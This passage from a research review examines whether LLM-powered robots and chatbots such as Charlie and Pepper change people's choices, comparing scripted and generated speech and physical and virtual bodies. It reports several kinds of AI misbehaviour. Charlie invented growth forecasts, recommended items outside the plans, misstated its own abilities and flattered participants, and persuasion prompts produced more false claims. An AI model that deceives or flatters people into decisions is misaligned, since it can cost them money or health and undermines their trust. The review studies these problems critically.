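Vonschallen and colleagues coded 72 conversations from 24 participants to check whether the different prompts had changed Charlie's behaviour. Agents with context-knowledge gave specific arguments in 84.6 per cent of their messages, compared with 59.2 per cent for the others. Agents with user-knowledge gave personalized arguments in 48.1 per cent of messages, compared with 17.8 per cent for the others. Charlie could adapt to what people told it even without user-knowledge. For example, it changed its advice when one participant asked it to consider their age.

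Some of the specific arguments were false. Charlie recommended smoothies that weren't in the nutrition plan and exercises that weren't in the fitness programmes. It also quoted nonexistent growth forecasts for the fictional companies. These fabrications came from agents that lacked context knowledge. The coders marked 26 passages with false information about the task and another 22 in which Charlie misrepresented its own abilities, for example by promising to be available at any time.

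The persuasion score counts a change of mind the same way whether the reason for it was true or invented. Someone who moved money because of a fictitious growth forecast would raise Charlie's score. With real investments, the same conversation could cost that person their savings. Agents with context-knowledge had a higher average score than the baseline agent, so the experiment provides no sign that accurate information made the agent less persuasive. But the researchers didn't test whether the false claims changed people's choices.

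Charlie also gave many compliments, such as "That sounds like a great plan!" In an exploratory analysis of the coded conversations, compliments were associated with more persuasion. An agent that gave a compliment in every message would score about 12 points higher than one that never did. Expressions of understanding were associated with lower ratings of the messages.

These results are a poor reason to make a robot flatter people. Charlie tended to compliment people when they agreed with it and to express understanding when they resisted. If a participant says she will add an hour of cardio and Charlie then praises her plan, the compliment comes after the persuasion. The researchers raise this possibility. They also tested 12 relationships between features of the messages and people's responses, which makes a chance finding more likely. Many of the disagreements between the two coders were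 about whether a passage was a compliment or an expression of understanding, and these two categories had opposite results.

Counting only the compliments that came before a participant first agreed would remove part of the problem, but assigning compliments at random would be better. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) did this with 224 people, but measured trust rather than compliance. Participants trusted the LLM less when it complimented them and adapted its position to theirs, and more when it adapted its position in a neutral tone. Compliments may therefore help or harm depending on what else the agent does.

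Pepper complimented people in the pilot too, whether or not they followed its advice. Because it did so in every group, the pilot can't show whether the compliments made any difference.

### Whether people would have changed anyway

Neither the pilot nor the online experiment had a group that allocated twice without hearing an argument. Some of the reported change may therefore come from the floor effect and regression to the mean, which tend to raise the lowest allocation when people answer again.

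A preference for equal shares could add to this. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports that people dividing a budget clearly preferred a 50–50 split to 60–40, even when the question didn't favour either. When 50–50 was the existing arrangement, 117 of 137 people kept it. The researchers had instructed Pepper and Charlie to promote the option with the smallest share, so their advice usually pointed towards a more equal division. Some of Charlie's arguments simply recommended a better balance. People may already have been moving that way, and they might have resisted an adviser that asked them to put everything into one company.

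Comparisons between versions of Charlie largely avoid this problem. They also provide indirect evidence on whether Charlie persuaded anyone, because a real difference between the versions' effects would mean that at least one version influenced people's choices. But the evidence for such differences is weak.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used an allocation task with a better control group. The researchers asked 299 Americans to imagine they were mayors dividing a budget among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Participants submitted a first allocation to GPT-3.5 Turbo, discussed it in a text chat and then made a final one. The researchers had randomly assigned them to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of the model, without telling them which.

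The largest changes came when the model's politics were opposite to the participant's. The table shows the average change in each department's share of the budget, in percentage points.

| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

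These changes are measured from before the chat to after it, so they include any drift. When Fisher and colleagues compared them with the changes in the neutral group, the Democrats' shifts on education and veterans were statistically significant, as were the Republicans' shifts on education and public safety. People who discussed the same budget with a neutral model didn't change similarly, so a preference for equal shares can't explain the results. An LLM adviser can therefore change how people divide resources, at least in a hypothetical text-based task.

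The control group talked with a neutral model, which could also have influenced their decisions. In another task in the same study, the neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans towards liberal positions on some topics. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the political slant beyond that of an ordinary conversation with the model. A robot study would ideally include both a neutral conversation about the task and a conversation about something unrelated as controls.

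The two studies by Vonschallen's group also can't show whether generated speech was better than a script. The preliminary study of prewritten messages isn't a fair comparison, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to either those messages or a conversation with Charlie. They could adapt the design of *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment on how LLMs affect people's values. Its control group saw one fixed, LLM-written response in the same chat window but couldn't reply. For the allocation task, researchers could prepare a fixed argument for each option and randomly assign some participants to read the one for their lowest choice.

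Neither study compared a physical robot with a substitute. The pilot changed Pepper's clothes but always used Pepper, and everyone in the online study saw Charlie on a screen. People followed Pepper's advice in 61 per cent of attempts and Charlie's in 45.8 per cent. The studies also differed in their participants, topics and language models, and Pepper spoke while Charlie wrote, so the gap may not be due to Pepper's physical presence. Measured by how much people changed their allocations, the two may have been about equally persuasive.

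## Whether generated conversation persuades more than scripted lines

At least two laboratories have built robots that can switch between scripted and generated speech. As of late 2026, however, there appears to be no published experiment that randomly assigned people to a scripted or an LLM robot and measured whether they changed a choice or belief. Vonschallen and colleagues looked at earlier work on LLM robots for their Pepper pilot and found tests of how well people accepted the robots and how well the robots performed tasks, including some that involved negotiating or giving advice. They found no tests of whether people's decisions moved towards the robot's suggestions. Their pilot measured this, but it had no scripted version.

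### Scripted and LLM robots compared

Pozzi, Nasato and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization and Generative Dialogue in Social Robotics for Eldercare*, compared three kinds of dialogue on TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm. They had long-term care homes in mind but ran the study in a university laboratory in May 2024. Eighteen younger adults (average age 22) and 18 older adults (average age 76) each had three conversations of about five minutes with the robot, in random order.

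In the scripted conversation, the robot delivered its next line whenever the participant finished speaking, regardless of what they had said. Each line opened with an acknowledgement that fits almost any remark, such as "I see", and ended with a question. In the other two conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the replies. For one of these, it also received a profile of the participant's education, work, interests and personality.

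After each conversation, participants filled in a questionnaire about their acceptance of the robot, including how much they trusted it, enjoyed talking to it and would want to use it. The ratings didn't differ significantly between the three dialogues (p = 0.23), but the pattern of ratings across dialogues differed between the age groups (p = 0.005). Younger people on average rated the scripted robot as less sociable, adaptive and useful than the LLM versions, while older people did not. No individual comparison remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

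This is weak evidence that the dialogues were equally acceptable. With 18 people in each age group and such a strict correction, a difference would have to be nearly one standard deviation for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it (if people's ratings of two versions correlate at 0.5). The LLM versions also took about 13 seconds to respond, compared with just under 10 for the script, so any benefit from more relevant replies had to make up for a longer wait.

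Even so, a robot that understood nothing kept up a conversation for five minutes without getting clearly worse ratings. This may be because the conversation was only meant to entertain. A robot health coach would have more trouble if a patient said her knee hurt and it replied "I see" and moved on to its next question.

Pozzi and colleagues didn't measure persuasion, but they could have with a small change. At the end of each conversation, TIAGo invited the participant to choose one of three film clips, songs or audiobook excerpts. If the robot had recommended one at random, the researchers could have counted how often participants followed the recommendation in each version.

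In *Evaluating Efficiency and Engagement in Scripted and LLM-Enhanced Human-Robot Interactions* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2025), a NAO robot mounted on a robotic forklift asked 15 people to pick up a box and place it on the forks. Each person did this once with scripted instructions and once with instructions from GPT-4o-mini, in random order. Eye-tracking glasses recorded which objects the participant was looking at, and the model received this information as text, so it could make remarks such as "It seems you are looking in the right direction".

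The median trust score was 44 with the LLM and 42 with the script, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.32). Ratings of the robot's likeability, intelligence and other qualities didn't differ significantly either. This study was also small. With 15 people, it had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 0.7 standard deviations or more, on the same assumption about correlation.

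Schreiter and colleagues didn't measure persuasion either. Participants had no reason to refuse to move a box, and the scripted robot repeated its instruction until they did. Compliance rates would therefore show very little about how persuasive each version was.

*Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) made a similar comparison and found no significant difference in usability. Perceived confidence was higher with the LLM (5.6 vs. 4.4, d = 0.81, p = 0.039). Some participants complained that the scripted robot repeated itself, and others complained that the LLM robot gave unsuitable answers after a long delay. Confidence may make people more willing to take advice, but the experiment did not test this, because it gave participants no advice they might have wanted to reject.

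### A scripted coach in a text chat

The closest text-based comparison is in *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Mair, 2026). Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling in which the coach draws out a person's own reasons for changing. Eighteen adults in Singapore each had three text sessions of about 20 minutes: one with an LLM coach called Aimi, one with a human who had basic training, and one with a scripted coach that offered a choice of ready-made answers.

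An expert then coded the transcripts for "change talk", meaning remarks in favour of changing one's behaviour rather than staying the same. The median share of change talk was 91 per cent with Aimi, 73 per cent with the human and 67 per cent with the script. Participants' own ratings, including how motivated they felt to change, didn't differ significantly.

The gap in change talk is hard to interpret as persuasion. With the scripted coach, people could only choose from answers the scriptwriter had provided, so their share of change talk partly depended on those options. They were also playing an inactive person, although 12 of the 18 already got the recommended amount of exercise. The order of the sessions wasn't fully random because it depended partly on when the human coach was available.

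### Conversation against a single message

In much larger experiments on political persuasion, with nearly 77,000 UK adults, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by an LLM instead of talking with one. Conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.94 percentage points (41 per cent) more than its message did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 by 3.60 points (52 per cent) more. These figures imply that each model's message moved opinions by about 7 points and its conversations by just over 10.

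A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the persuasive effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. These figures cover only conversations, so they don't show whether the advantage over a written message also lasted.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no such advantage. They ran two experiments in the United States, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on how schools should handle controversial topics. GPT-4 argued against each person's initial position, or in either direction if the person was neutral (always for more immigration in the first experiment, because of a programming error). The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four approaches:

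- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
- a six-turn motivational interview, in which the model asked questions and introduced no new arguments

The persuasive approaches generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with two control groups, which read or chatted about board games. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the generic message. The motivational interview tended to be the weakest approach and had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration.

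The Hebrew experiment by Havin and Kleinman also found little difference between formats. People changed 19.2 per cent of their answers after chatting with the bot and 18.4 per cent after reading its paragraphs. With human partners, the figures were 23.6 and 21.2 per cent. Confidence rose significantly after chats with the bot but not after its paragraphs. That doesn't show that the formats differed, and a direct comparison favoured the simpler explanation that confidence changed similarly in both.

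In a trial on vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) compared two chatbots with public health materials for parents. One outcome was whether parents wanted follow-up material. Compared with the public health materials, the odds were 1.52 times as high with a default chatbot (plausible range 0.79 to 2.93) and 1.02 times as high with a more conversational one (0.58 to 1.80). These results are compatible with a substantial benefit from chatting or a moderate disadvantage. The chatbots didn't write the public health materials, so any difference could come from the content as well as the format.

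### Why the results differ

The three political experiments differed in almost every aspect of their design.

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Argyle and colleagues | Havin and Kleinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the conversation | GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, reworded by GPT-4o |
| Topic | One political issue at a time | Immigration or schools | Five policy questions in one chat |
| Length of conversation | 7 turns and 9 minutes on average | 6 turns, a few minutes at most | No fixed length |
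| Text for comparison | 200-word message | One message | One paragraph per question |
| Advantage of conversation | 2.9 to 3.6 points | None detected | 0.8 points, not significant |

Limited statistical power alone could explain much of the disagreement. In the American experiments, a message moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. If conversation were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive, as in the British experiments, it would add only 1.0 to 2.1 points. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. They could therefore have missed an advantage of that relative size, although their results showed no sign of one.

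The Hebrew experiment was much less precise. In each format with the bot, 50 people answered five questions each, giving 250 answers. If these answers were independent, the plausible range for the difference between formats would run from about 6 points in favour of paragraphs to nearly 8 in favour of chatting. Answers from the same person are probably related, which would make the range wider.

Spontaneous changes make an advantage even harder to detect. After reading, people changed 18.4 per cent of their answers. If 10 per cent of all answers would have changed anyway, the paragraphs persuaded people on only 8.4 per cent of questions, and a conversation that was 41 per cent more persuasive would add about 3.4 percentage points. Detecting that difference with 80 per cent power would take more than 400 people per format, even if all their answers were independent.

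Havin and Kleinman also ran a Bayesian test, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. They report that it strongly supported "no difference" between the bot's two formats, by a factor of 13.4. Their notation would normally mean support for a difference, but their reading fits the nearly identical percentages. Such tests usually compare "no difference" with a broad range of possible differences, including large ones, so they can favor "no difference" even when one format has a small advantage.

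Another explanation is that the conversations offered different amounts of information. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned their models to different persuasion strategies. Models prompted to provide facts and evidence changed opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

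The model in the American direct-persuasion chats was told to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other, which may have kept it from presenting a lot of evidence. One-sentence summaries of its arguments looked much the same whether it wrote a message or held a conversation. The summaries are too short to show how many facts supported each argument, but they suggest that people who chatted got broadly similar arguments to people who read a message. In the Hebrew chats, a second model summarized the bot's messages and matched them to the user's style, which probably removed some detail.

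However, extra facts may not fully explain the British results. At 0.3 points per claim, GPT-4o's conversations would have needed about ten more claims than its message to produce the 2.94-point advantage, but the average conversation across all models and prompts contained only 5.6 claims. This calculation is rough, because GPT-4o may have made more claims than average and the 0.3 figure comes from comparing whole strategies that also differed in other ways. Still, other benefits of conversation, such as answering objections or keeping people's attention for nine minutes, may also have contributed.

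Differences between models may matter as much as the format. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that were probably the same size but were trained differently after the initial stage. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger difference than that between a conversation with GPT-4o and a message it wrote. Results from the older GPT-4 may therefore not reliably predict how much conversation adds with a different model.

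How researchers measured attitudes could also have affected the results. In the British experiments, people rated their agreement with the specific position the model defended. Argyle and colleagues averaged three questions, which for immigration covered border spending, the number of immigrants and visas for workers. A conversation might change someone's mind about visas without affecting the other two answers, which would shrink the average effect and any difference between formats.

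The conspiracy experiments by Costello's group imply that a full dialogue was about 27 per cent more persuasive than a tailored message. The plausible range runs from no advantage to about 70 per cent, so the results are consistent with either view. Overall, the evidence suggests that conversation with an LLM can be more persuasive than a message, but that letting people reply doesn't guarantee it.

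### How much results vary between studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 comparisons between LLMs and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was almost zero, at 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the LLMs, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. But about 76 per cent of the variation between results appeared to reflect real differences between the studies rather than chance, so LLMs may still do clearly better or worse than people in some situations.

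The format of the exchange did not significantly explain this variation on its own. When the researchers also accounted for the model and topic, LLMs performed 0.49 standard deviations worse, relative to humans, with single messages than in conversation. But they estimated six quantities from 12 results, and they warn that the analysis may have fitted chance patterns.

The estimate is fragile because the format of the studies varied along with their models and topics. All the comparisons using Claude were conversations, and all those using GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 were single messages. GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its messages were about health. To separate format from topic, the analysis had to estimate the difference between health and politics from the other studies, mainly those using older models. That adjustment accounts for about 0.22 of the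 0.49.

Even a reliable estimate would show only whether conversation favours LLMs over humans, not whether it persuades more than scripted lines. The conversational studies compared an LLM with a human who was also having a conversation, and the other studies compared messages written by each. If conversation makes both equally more persuasive, this analysis would find no effect of format.

### Persuasion and accuracy

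Someone can check every sentence of a script before a robot speaks it, but an LLM robot may introduce a new claim in each conversation. In the British experiments, the techniques that made LLMs more persuasive often also made them less accurate. An LLM with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate overall.

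The prompt to use facts and evidence lowered the share of accurate claims, from 78 to 62 per cent for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. With this prompt, the model also made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise, so a listener would hear nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two. The March 2025 version was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but less accurate overall by 12.5 percentage points.

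More accurate models weren't always less persuasive. Training two open-source models, one small and one large, on successful conversations made their claims about 5 percentage points more accurate overall, without significantly changing how persuasive they were. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to use fabricated information. It made slightly more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. The false claims may therefore be a by-product of producing a lot of information, rather than the reason people change their minds.

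### From static messages to scripted robots

A static message is only partly like a scripted robot. Both use words that someone chose beforehand, but the robot can ask questions, pause for an answer and spread its argument over several turns. Some of the advantage of conversation in the British experiments may come from these features. If so, switching a robot from a good script to an LLM would increase persuasion by less than the 41 to 52 per cent found in those experiments.

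A scripted robot could instead be less persuasive than a written message if it asks for someone's opinion and then ignores the answer, which would leave an LLM more to gain. People don't expect a written message to respond, but they might find such a robot more annoying than one that never asked. TIAGo's script avoided most of this problem because nothing depended on the answers.

Scriptwriters can also prepare replies to common objections. For a robot that promotes flexibility training, they could easily foresee "I don't have time" or "I find it boring". An LLM should have a larger advantage when objections are harder to predict, as when a patient has an unusual combination of illnesses. But the robot's advice would also be hardest to check in advance in these cases.

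Some systems combine scripted and generated conversation. Mair's LLM coach followed a fixed sequence of stages, from building rapport to making a plan, but generated its replies within each stage. A robot could similarly choose from a list of checked facts and use an LLM to fit them to what the person has said. If fabricated claims add nothing to persuasion, a robot limited to such a list might lose little of its influence, provided the list can answer the objections people raise.

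## Whether a physical body adds persuasive power

An app can give the same generated advice as a robot for much less money, so a clinic choosing between them needs to know whether the robot's body makes the advice more persuasive. Many experiments have compared physically present robots with virtual agents, and most found some advantage for the robot. But few measured persuasion, and most were done before robots used LLMs.

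### The case for a robot in the room

*Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) reviews 65 experiments that compared physical robots with virtual agents. It covers how people perceived the agent and how well they performed a task with it. The physical robot did better in 41 experiments and had mixed but mostly positive results in another 10. Ten found no difference, and four favoured the virtual agent wholly or mostly.

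This tally probably overstates how useful the body is. It gives a tiny experiment the same weight as a large one, and a robot that people merely liked better counts as much as one whose advice they followed. Researchers are also more likely to publish results that show a difference than results that don't.

Here too, how much people say they like a robot can differ from how they behave towards it. In an experiment by Segura and colleagues that the review describes, people chose to interact with a physical robot more often than with its virtual version and found it "less annoying", but their ratings of the two didn't reflect that preference.

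Some of the older evidence concerns compliance. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022), another review, reports that people tend to comply more with instructions from a robot than from a tablet, apparently because they are keener to interact with the robot.

*Too good to be true* (2024) tested whether people would accept an offer, a simple form of compliance. A human or a robot offered them a cookie, or a cookie and two dollars, either in person or on a screen. The table shows how many times higher the odds of acceptance were in person than on a screen. The odds are the number of people who accept for each one who refuses. The paper reports the first figure, and the other three follow from the coefficients of its statistical model.

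| Odds of accepting in person, relative to on a screen | Cookie | Cookie and $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Robot | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Being in the room helped the human much more than it helped the robot, and for the plain cookie that difference is statistically significant (p = 0.005). Part of the reason is that the robot had less to gain, since on the screen the odds of accepting its cookie were already 2.9 times the odds of accepting the human's. The coefficients alone don't show whether 1.6 and 0.7 differ from 1, the value that means no effect. So people may accept slightly more from a robot in the room, but it would be wrong to assume that a robot's presence affects them the way a person's does.

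### What the body might be doing

One proposed reason is that a robot in the same room as someone may trigger social responses that evolved for dealing with other people, such as a reluctance to ignore a request. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* also mentions that physical robots can cause physiological arousal, and that people feel more empathy for a physical robot than for a virtual one when they watch it appear to experience pain.

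Gaze and gesture are the other main ways a body might add persuasive power. In the fable experiment by Ham's group, the robot persuaded people more when it looked at them, while gestures helped, if at all, only in combination with gaze. An animated character can also look at people and gesture, so if these behaviors account for most of the body's effect, a well-animated character on a screen might be nearly as persuasive as a robot.

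A 2008 experiment that *Appearance* (2021) describes helps to separate these causes. It compared four versions of a robot:

- the robot itself, in the same room
- a life-size video projection of the robot, which was somewhere else
- a life-size projection of a virtual copy
- the virtual copy on a computer screen

People's responses generally became less favourable in that order. The drop from the robot to its video projection can't be due to appearance or size, so it is evidence that physical presence matters. The other two drops suggest that looking real and being large also help. But these were general responses to the robot, and people who respond favourably to a robot won't necessarily take its advice.

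### Real robots and virtual copies

Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, challenge the idea that physical presence matters much. Their meta-analysis covers 34 studies that compared a physical robot with a virtual or filmed version of a similar robot. They measured the effect as a correlation, where zero means no difference and negative values appear to mean that the virtual version did worse.

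| Outcome | Studies in main analysis | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| How humanlike the robot seemed | 11 | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 |
| Social presence (feeling that someone is there) | 9 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 |
| Engagement | 9 | −0.19 | −0.42 to 0.04 |

None of the differences is significant, and Esterwood and colleagues conclude that virtual robots are viable alternatives for research. The results support this conclusion fairly well for how humanlike the robot seems, but not for engagement. The correlation of −0.19 for engagement corresponds to a d of about 0.4, and the lower end of the interval to a d of about 0.9, which would be a large advantage for the physical robot. Between 64 and 79 per cent of the variation in the studies' results appeared to come from real differences between the studies, so the body may matter in some situations and not in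 others.

Persuasion wasn't among the three outcomes Esterwood and colleagues analyzed. They discuss an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues, which found that physical robots had an advantage on objective measures but not on people's ratings. Following a robot's advice is an objective measure, so a physical body could also help with persuasion. Esterwood and colleagues found no significant advantage on objective measures of engagement, but they had only five studies, and their interval ran from −0.61 to 0.26.

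Their meta-analysis also leaves out comparisons between a robot and something very different, such as a chatbot. It therefore tests whether the robot has to be in the room, not whether a language model gains anything from having a face and arms.

### Pepper against a voice chatbot

The closest test with an LLM is the experiment by Darwesh and colleagues, in which Pepper and a voice chatbot both ran on GPT-4o. Sixty people first read a news article about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman with family and money problems. They then talked with one of the agents about her and a fundraiser that needed volunteers to stuff envelopes, and afterwards wrote down how many hours they would volunteer. The researchers also prompted each agent to use either an empathetic or a neutral tone, which made four groups of 15 people.

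| Average hours offered (standard deviation) | Empathetic | Neutral | Both tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper | 3.4 (2.97) | 4.0 (2.93) | 3.7 |
| Voice chatbot | 4.6 (2.03) | 3.0 (3.00) | 3.8 |

Averaged over the two tones, people offered Pepper 0.1 hours less than they offered the chatbot. Darwesh and colleagues don't report how uncertain this difference is, but it follows from the standard deviations. Each group mean counts for half in the comparison, which divides its variance by four, and there were 15 people per group:

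standard error = √[(2.97² + 2.93² + 2.03² + 3.00²) ÷ (4 × 15)] = 0.71 hours

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to +1.3 hours. Pepper's body could therefore have cut the offers by about 40 per cent from the chatbot's average of 3.8 hours, or raised them by about a third. Either would be a moderate effect, around half a standard deviation. The experiment makes a very large effect unlikely, but it can't show that the body makes no difference. Narrowing the interval to half an hour on each side would take about 470 people.

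Darwesh and colleagues used a one-way analysis of variance, which treats the four groups as unrelated and tests whether any of their means differ. It doesn't separate the effect of the body from that of the tone, although the study's two-by-two design makes that possible.

They report the result as F(3, 26) = 0.341, with p = 0.796. The second number in the brackets should be the number of participants minus the number of groups, which is 56. A value of 26 would fit an analysis of only 30 people. It may be a misprint, because the p-values for two of the questionnaire results, on trust and interaction quality, match 56, not 26. But that misprint can't explain the F of 0.341, because the published means and standard deviations give an F of 0.96 (p = 0.42). Either they or the reported F must be wrong, though the difference between groups is not significant in either case.

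Separating the two factors also shows an interaction of −2.2 hours, which the one-way test does not show. Compared with the neutral prompt, the empathetic prompt was associated with 1.6 more hours for the chatbot and 0.6 fewer for Pepper. The interaction's confidence interval runs from −5.1 to 0.7, so this could easily be chance. Even if the pattern is real, tone is a doubtful explanation, because participants rated the agents with the neutral prompt as slightly more empathetic than those with the empathetic prompt.

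Even a much larger version of this experiment might have found little difference between the robot and the chatbot, because neither may have persuaded anyone. The experiment can't show whether they did, since all participants read the article before the conversation and no group skipped the conversation. If the article had already settled how many hours people would offer, the conversation had no persuasive effect for a body to increase. Participants also complained about slow replies and repeated questions, and the model sometimes invented websites and places. Only 5 of the 30 people who met Pepper and 6 of the 30 who used the chatbot described the interaction as pleasant.

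### Better ratings for the same words

Other experiments with LLMs have examined what people think of the robot. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024) had 32 people use the same GPT-3.5 model as a text chat, a voice and a Pepper robot. For the voice version, they hid Pepper behind a screen so that people heard the same voice through the same speech system, which is the kind of control needed to test the effect of the body.

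They randomly assigned each person to one of four tasks, which the person then did with all three agents:

- choosing what to pack for a trip
- making up a story together
- learning to prepare a café drink
- haggling over a second-hand item

Participants' ratings varied too much to be very informative, so the researchers relied mainly on interviews. People preferred the robot for tasks that involved building a connection or thinking something over together. They liked it less when the model was long-winded or made logical errors, and some found the robot unnerving. The body also raised their expectations, and they wanted more sophisticated gestures and other non-verbal cues from a robot that could talk so well.

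The haggling task came close to measuring persuasion. The agent had to sell the item for as much as possible and the participant had to pay as little as possible, so the agreed price would have shown whether Pepper sold better with its body than with its voice alone. The researchers measured ratings, the length of people's messages and the number of errors, but not the price. With about eight people per task, they could have detected only a large difference in price.

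People wrote longer messages to the text agent than they spoke to the voice agent or the robot (p < 0.001), particularly when making up a story. This was the only clear behavioural result. A text agent may therefore have more information about its user. Comparing a robot with a text chatbot mixes this difference with the effect of the body, and the robot also delivers the model's replies more slowly, at speaking pace.

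Biswas and Murray (2026), in *Does Embodiment Still Matter?*, found a much stronger preference for the robot. In their experiment, 32 people talked with both a Pepper robot and a laptop that used the same Llama model. All of them preferred Pepper, and they rated it higher for naturalness, engagement and sense of connection.

They also rated Pepper's responses as more relevant (p = 0.027) and easier to understand (p = 0.005). Since the same model wrote the responses for both, Pepper's body may have made arguments of the same quality seem better, which could make a robot more persuasive. But participants who had just used both a robot and a laptop in a study of robots could have guessed which one the researchers hoped would do better, and rated it higher for that reason. A general liking for Pepper could also have raised all its ratings without making anyone more likely to follow its advice.

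A physical body isn't always an advantage. *Botson* (2026) describes a low-cost LLM robot whose users preferred the voice of a voice-only agent because the robot's voice sounded more robotic. They also had to press a button before talking to the robot, whereas they could speak freely to the voice agent, although it sometimes interrupted them. Physical robots often have such handicaps, and an experiment that doesn't account for them will attribute their effects to the body itself.

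Giving an LLM an on-screen body doesn't always improve its ratings. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared an LLM that had only a voice with one that had an animated human figure. On scales from 0 to 10, the voice-only version scored slightly higher for trust (7.5 against 7.05) and clearly higher for effectiveness (8.15 against 7.2). The comparison didn't test physical presence.

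### The novelty of meeting a robot

Most people have never talked with a robot, including 11 of the 12 participants in the Pepper pilot by Vonschallen's group. Everyone has used a laptop, so comparing a robot with a laptop also compares something new with something familiar. A person may listen closely to Pepper at first because it is exciting, then ignore it within days. Novelty could also reduce persuasion if people watch the robot's hands so closely that they miss its argument.

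If novelty explains the robot's advantage, the advantage should shrink as people get used to the robot. Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, found that it grew over two weeks. They asked 26 university students to do daily exercises at home, based on a therapy that teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. GPT-3.5 guided the exercises through either a chatbot or Blossom, a small crocheted robot that moved its head as it spoke. The researchers coded the students' replies.

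| Share of replies | First day | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing opinions, judgments or emotions: robot | 27% | 42% |
| Revealing opinions, judgments or emotions: chatbot | 20% | 12% |
| Actively engaged: robot | 84% | 90% |
| Actively engaged: chatbot | 79% | 69% |

The difference in trend between robot and chatbot was significant for both measures (p = 0.01 for personal disclosures and p = 0.03 for engagement). The robot's lead was larger at the end, whereas a simple novelty effect would have faded. But only 14 students had the robot and 12 the chatbot, and two weeks may be too short for a robot to become boring. The robot also spoke through its own speaker, so its voice could explain some of the difference.

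The students revealed more to the robot, but Kian and colleagues didn't test whether it could change their minds. When people disclose more, a model has more information it can use to tailor its arguments. But personal information added very little to persuasion in the large chatbot experiments by Hackenburg's group, so the extra disclosure may not make a robot much more persuasive.

Darwesh and colleagues found another hint that novelty isn't the robot's main attraction. Among the people who talked with Pepper, those who already knew the robot rated the interaction at 4.66 on average, against 3.90 for the others (p = 0.017). Novelty should have made the newcomers more enthusiastic. But people who already know Pepper may simply like robots. The paper also reports one degree of freedom for this test, which can't be right for 30 people, so the p-value may be unreliable.

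A better test would let people spend several sessions with the robot or the loudspeaker before either one tries to persuade them, so that novelty affects the result less. Whether novelty should count depends on where the robot will work. Most customers meet a shop robot only once, so the shop benefits even if they buy more because the robot is new, but that effect may not last when a robot coaches the same patient for a year.

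### Arguing back less

A Pepper robot may persuade people more easily than a text chatbot because it is obviously a machine, while a chatbot can pass for a human. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An LLM wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view. The researchers told some participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with another participant.

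People who thought their partner was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They expressed less open disagreement, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. The proposed explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but think of an AI's position as fixed, so arguing with it seems pointless. Arguing makes people come up with reasons for what they already believe, so those who don't argue would be easier to persuade.

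The researchers tested this explanation by changing how much people wanted to argue. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or asked them to try to persuade their partner, participants argued more and the AI's advantage over a supposed human shrank. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer. These results fit the explanation well, because each change targets a different part of the process. They also show that the effect depends on conversation, so it wouldn't help a robot that only makes announcements.

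Some evidence suggests that the label doesn't matter. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which belief in conspiracy theories fell whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. Differences in topic may explain the conflicting results. Someone who prefers morning exercise can easily think of another reason for it, so being willing to argue is a good defence against persuasion. It may help less against detailed factual evidence about a supposed plot.

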